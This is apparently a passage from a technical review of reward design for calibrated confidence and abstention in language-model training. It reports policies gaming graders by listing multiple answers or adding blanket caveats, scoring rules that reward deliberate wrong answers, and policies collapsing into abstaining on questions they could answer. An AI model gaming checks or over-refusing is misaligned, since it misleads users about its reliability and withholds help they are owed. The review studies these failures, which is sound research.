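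John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this problem in the 2023 talk that inspired Goldberg's main argument. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he said that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit a mistake, and that reinforcement learning then has to teach it when to do so. He thought this was feasible for simple questions, because models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer. But a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers is better without usefully indicating how much better. The size of the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores reflects how consistently labellers agree. Labellers sometimes lack the information to check a claim, and then they reward whatever sounds right.

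In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep hallucinating because of the way developers test them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A pretrained model will inevitably make some errors of this kind, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks set L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

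Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, which is the value of L that makes t the break-even chance of being right. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) One model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the penalty is hidden, which model scores best depends on the penalty's size. They acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and how strongly the model expressed doubt.

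This argument shows what an ideal test-taker would do. Several groups have since trained policies with similar rewards and found that the policies don't always learn to do the same.

### Reward models favour confident wording

Without such a design, a learned reward can discourage doubt even when the doubt is justified. Zhou and colleagues scored different wordings with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and doubtful ones −1.86. Despite this large gap in scores, doubtful wording was only slightly more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%) in the preference datasets behind that model. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so labellers seem to have disliked doubt without favouring emphatic certainty.

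Disliking hedged answers may be partly reasonable. In one test of chat models on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for emphatic ones. But a reward model that learns from such patterns to treat hedging as a sign of error can also penalise hedged answers that are right.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed that confound by comparing two copies of the same RewardBench completion, one with a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a random rating from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence rating, even when the completion was bad.

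The team tried two remedies. One trains the reward model further, on pairs in which the better completion should score higher with high confidence and the worse one should score higher with low confidence. With a Llama 3 policy, this cut calibration error on school mathematics by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

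reward = r + 2 · (r − average) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, the average is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With an average of 0.3, an answer that scores 1.2 gets a reward of 1.92 if it states 90% confidence and 0.48 if it states 10%. Calibration improved with this method too, but the formula doesn't favor stating an honest probability. The adjustment is linear in s, so stating 0 or 1 always gives the highest expected reward.

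Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A correction based on a hidden-state direction that captures hedging reduced the bias in all of them. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) still lists a preference for assertive language among the biases it tests for.

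### Separate rewards for wrong answers and abstentions

If a developer can check answers against a reference, the simplest remedy is to reward abstention separately. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models by GRPO with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the break-even chance at 50%. For comparison, they trained other copies that got −1 for abstaining as well. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in percent, averaged over four sets of factual questions:

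| Documents supplied | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None (starting model) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No | Abstention counts as wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| No | Abstention earns 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Yes | None (starting model) | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Yes | Abstention counts as wrong | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Abstention earns 0 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

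When given documents, the policy that could abstain without penalty gave 7.8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the one that couldn't, but 28.9 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher for any L above 0.27. Without documents, it gave almost as many correct answers as the starting model and less than half as many wrong ones, so it must have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

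In GRPO, "I don't know" has a positive advantage when the average reward in its group is negative. With L = 1, that happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones, meaning the share of attempted answers that are right is below the break-even chance.

### Scoring a stated probability

A policy trained at L = 1 learns one threshold, which may be too low for medical advice and too high for a pub quiz. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid choosing a threshold during training by having the policy state a probability q that its answer is right. Their reward combines correctness with a Brier score:

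reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². An honest probability is therefore the best one to state, and because p² rises with p, the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability gets the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to correctness can reward deliberate mistakes. If q is the stated probability of being right, the logarithmic score deducts −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 earns 0. The deliberate mistake earns more whenever the policy's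 best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. A reward for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. The improvement therefore carries over to unfamiliar questions, but an error of 0.21 is still too large for users to rely on the stated probabilities.

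Rewards for stated probabilities also differ in how they penalize overstatement and understatement. With the Brier score, overstating the probability by 10 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 10 points. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a family of rewards whose expected value is highest at the true probability but falls more slowly when the policy overstates it. For one of these rewards (k = 10), if the true probability is 50%, stating 70% loses about a third less expected reward than stating 30%. A policy that can't judge its chances exactly may therefore earn more by overstating them.

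### Small changes in the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for "I don't know", with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If abstaining earns r, the break-even chance is (1 + r)/2. They trained Granite, a model with 2 billion parameters, and Qwen3, with 4 billion, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The results, in percent, were:

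| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Granite correct | Granite "I don't know" | Qwen3 correct | Qwen3 "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 0 | 60.6 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15.0 | 78 | 55.7 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 41 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, abstaining never earns more than guessing, because a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. As the reward rose from there, Qwen3 gradually became more cautious, and at 0.3 only 10.3% of its answers were wrong, down from 32.5% before training. Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. The test had only about 100 questions, but that is enough to establish such a large change.

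On open-ended mathematics, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand, on examples that included random abstentions, raised the abstention rate after reinforcement learning to 39%. But that model gave correct answers only 35% of the time, compared with 66% for reinforcement learning alone.

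Some rewards for abstention teach the narrower skill of detecting unanswerable questions. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about dated events, some of which had no answer in the supplied text. "No Answer" earned 1 if the question was unanswerable and 0 otherwise, the same as a wrong answer. Training improved the detection of unanswerable questions by 20% compared with supervised fine-tuning, but the models remained overconfident. That fits the incentive, since a guess on an answerable question never scores lower than "No Answer" and may score higher.

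### How a penalty can silence a policy

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits Granite's abstention. Suppose L is 4 and the policy is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the prompts and 20% on the hard half. Answering earns an average reward of 0.5 on an easy prompt and −3 on a hard one, so the policy should answer only the easy ones. But if it starts by answering everything, its average reward is −1.25 per prompt. Training then shifts the parameters that affect all prompts towards "I don't know", so the policy abstains more on the easy prompts too.

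In principle, training could later teach the policy to answer the easy prompts again. Let v be the logit for answering, so that the policy answers with probability σ(v). For one prompt, the reward changes v at a rate of

σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · (expected reward for answering)

and the KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ at a rate of

β · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · (v₀ − v)

Both contain the factor σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Once answers are rare, the policy almost never samples the correct answers that would reveal which questions it can answer, and the KL penalty barely restrains it. If the reference policy answers 88% of the time, the KL penalty for never answering is only 2.12 · β, or about 0.02 with β = 0.01. Meanwhile, the average reward rises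 from −1.25 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another distortion. If a group contains one answer and otherwise only abstentions, the answer's advantage is positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong, but its size is the same in both cases, whatever L is. When answers are this rare, the policy learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer wanted a threshold of 80%.

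The proof requires that answering every prompt loses on average, that prompts share a bounded signal of confidence, and that abstaining is a separate action. If each prompt had its own parameter, the model would learn to answer the easy prompts and abstain on the hard ones, as intended. Granite's results match the condition about average loss. Before training, it was right on 46.8% of the medical questions. It kept answering when the break-even chance was 37.5%, but mostly or entirely stopped when it was 50% or 65%. Qwen3 started at 67.5%, above every break-even chance in the table.

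Che and colleagues produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They tracked 500 questions that it could answer. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs without the reward signal from hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and recovered on most of the questions only after about 6,000 updates.

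These experiments used training questions chosen so that answering everything would earn a negative average reward. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* did not collapse because its training questions may not have met that condition, and because its penalty of 1 is the one GRPO already imposes. However, the *TruthRL* policies trained without documents also kept answering, and always answering would have scored below zero on all four of their tests. Either the training questions were easier than the test questions, or a negative average reward doesn't always lead to collapse. Nobody has yet tested the theory on refusals that a model can phrase freely at any point in its answer.

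### Answer in training, abstain afterwards

The proposed repair is to remove "I don't know" from training. The policy answers every question and reports a confidence q, and the reward is

α · c + 1 − (q − c)²

with c again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers whose confidence is too low. Because the policy always answers, it keeps getting evidence about what it knows.

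The weight α on correctness should be above 1. If the policy has a chance p of being right and honestly reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is 1 + (α − 1) · p + p². With α = 0, the expected reward would fall as p rose from 0 to 0.5, so the policy could gain by giving worse answers to hard questions and honestly reporting low confidence. The reward that Damani and colleagues used corresponds to α = 1, where the incentive to improve disappears only at p = 0.

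With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions after thresholding to answering about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. In these runs a small trained layer computed the confidence from the model's hidden states, so the results don't show that the model could reliably state its confidence in words.

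An October test supports separating the answer from the decision to show it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, put a confidence threshold t in each prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which is the usual rule divided by 1 + L. They compared reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with methods that left the model unchanged and filtered its answers. One filter used the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, rescaled on labelled examples. The other was a copy of the model trained to recognise correct answers. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the training prompts had not included, the results were:

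| Method | Score on TriviaQA | Questions answered (%) | Wrong among those answered (%) | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.279 |
| Best version trained by reinforcement learning | +0.009 | 27.6 | 22.1 | −0.023 |
| Filter using the model's own estimate | +0.024 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −0.031 |
| Filter trained to recognise correct answers | +0.042 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −0.012 |
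| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the original model's losses, mainly by making it answer less often. The trained filter did best on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, a dataset not used to train or calibrate either filter, every method did worse than never answering.

Basing the reward on the stated threshold, instead of a fixed threshold of 0.75, raised the TriviaQA score by 0.036, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to +0.084. The threshold is hard to learn partly because of how advantages are calculated. If all eight completions in a group are answers, right ones earn 1 more than wrong ones at any threshold, so the advantages don't depend on the threshold. The policy can learn what the threshold means only from groups that mix answers with abstentions.

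The comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, which had 504 training questions while the filter had 2,000. The grader also required an exact match with a reference answer. In a check of 150 responses, chosen to cover different kinds of outcome, it wrongly rejected 40.

### Hedging to exploit the grader

All these calculations assume that the grader detects a hedge and deducts the right amount for it. If the grader gives full credit whenever the right answer appears somewhere in the text, the policy can write "1877, or possibly 1867" and get full credit if either year is right. Listing every year from 1800 to 1900 would make full credit even more likely.

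In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) let a policy answer with a list, but they fix the number of answers and require a probability for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared difference between each answer's probability and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If only one answer can be right, the probabilities must add up to no more than 1. A policy can then list 1877 at 70% and 1867 at 30%, but it can't claim to be sure of both. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way made its sets of answers more complete but had mixed effects on the accuracy of its first choice. On medical diagnoses, the first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a policy trained to give a single answer and a probability. On programming tasks, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the single-answer policy.

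A policy can also add a caveat to every answer. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and L = 4, this doesn't raise its reward, because it loses half a point on each answer it is sure of. But it does raise the reward if the grader gives full credit to right answers despite the caveat and doesn't penalize wrong answers that have one. InstructGPT's long, hedging answers to simple questions show that a policy can also learn to be too cautious. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, because a language-model judge that sometimes credits hedged text weakens the incentive to be honest.

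*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, counts hedges. A program searches each caption for words such as "possibly", "perhaps" and "seems", and allows more of them in longer captions. Each hedge above the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value. This discourages indiscriminate caution, but the program can't distinguish justified doubts from unjustified ones. It also misses any hedge that isn't on its list, so training may teach the policy to hedge in other words.

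### Doubt in long answers

A single decision to answer or abstain makes little sense for a long answer. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 36%. If one error makes the whole biography wrong, a policy that answers only when it is at least 80% confident should refuse to write it, even though a reader would probably prefer a biography with one false claim to none at all. Kalai and colleagues note that counting degrees of error would be more natural in such cases. Schulman gave the example of a single mistake in 100 lines of code, and added that an answer can mislead without containing anything strictly false.

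Applying the rule to each claim works better in principle. With the earlier values of a, b and L, the policy would state a claim plainly if its chance of being true is above 86%, hedge it between 67% and 86%, and leave it out below that. The grader would then need to judge whether each claim is true and which claims each hedge covers. "I'm not certain, but I believe they are Phobos and Deimos, discovered in 1877" hedges both the moons and the year. If the policy is unsure only of the year, "The moons are Phobos and Deimos, probably discovered in 1877" is more informative, but a program that counts hedges would treat the two answers alike.

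Words such as "probably" also have no agreed numerical value, and exact probabilities quickly become awkward, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues proposed judging a text by what a reader can predict after reading it. Another language model plays the reader and gives probabilities for the answers to related questions, so the grader doesn't have to assign a value to each hedge. The policy gets a higher reward when those probabilities fit the true answers. Suppose "probably discovered in 1877" leads the reader to put 70% on 1877. The policy gets a small penalty if the date is right. If the date is wrong, the penalty is much larger, but still smaller than if the text had made the reader certain. The reward covers only the claims that the questions ask about, and it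 teaches useful wording only if the simulated reader interprets "probably" much as people do.
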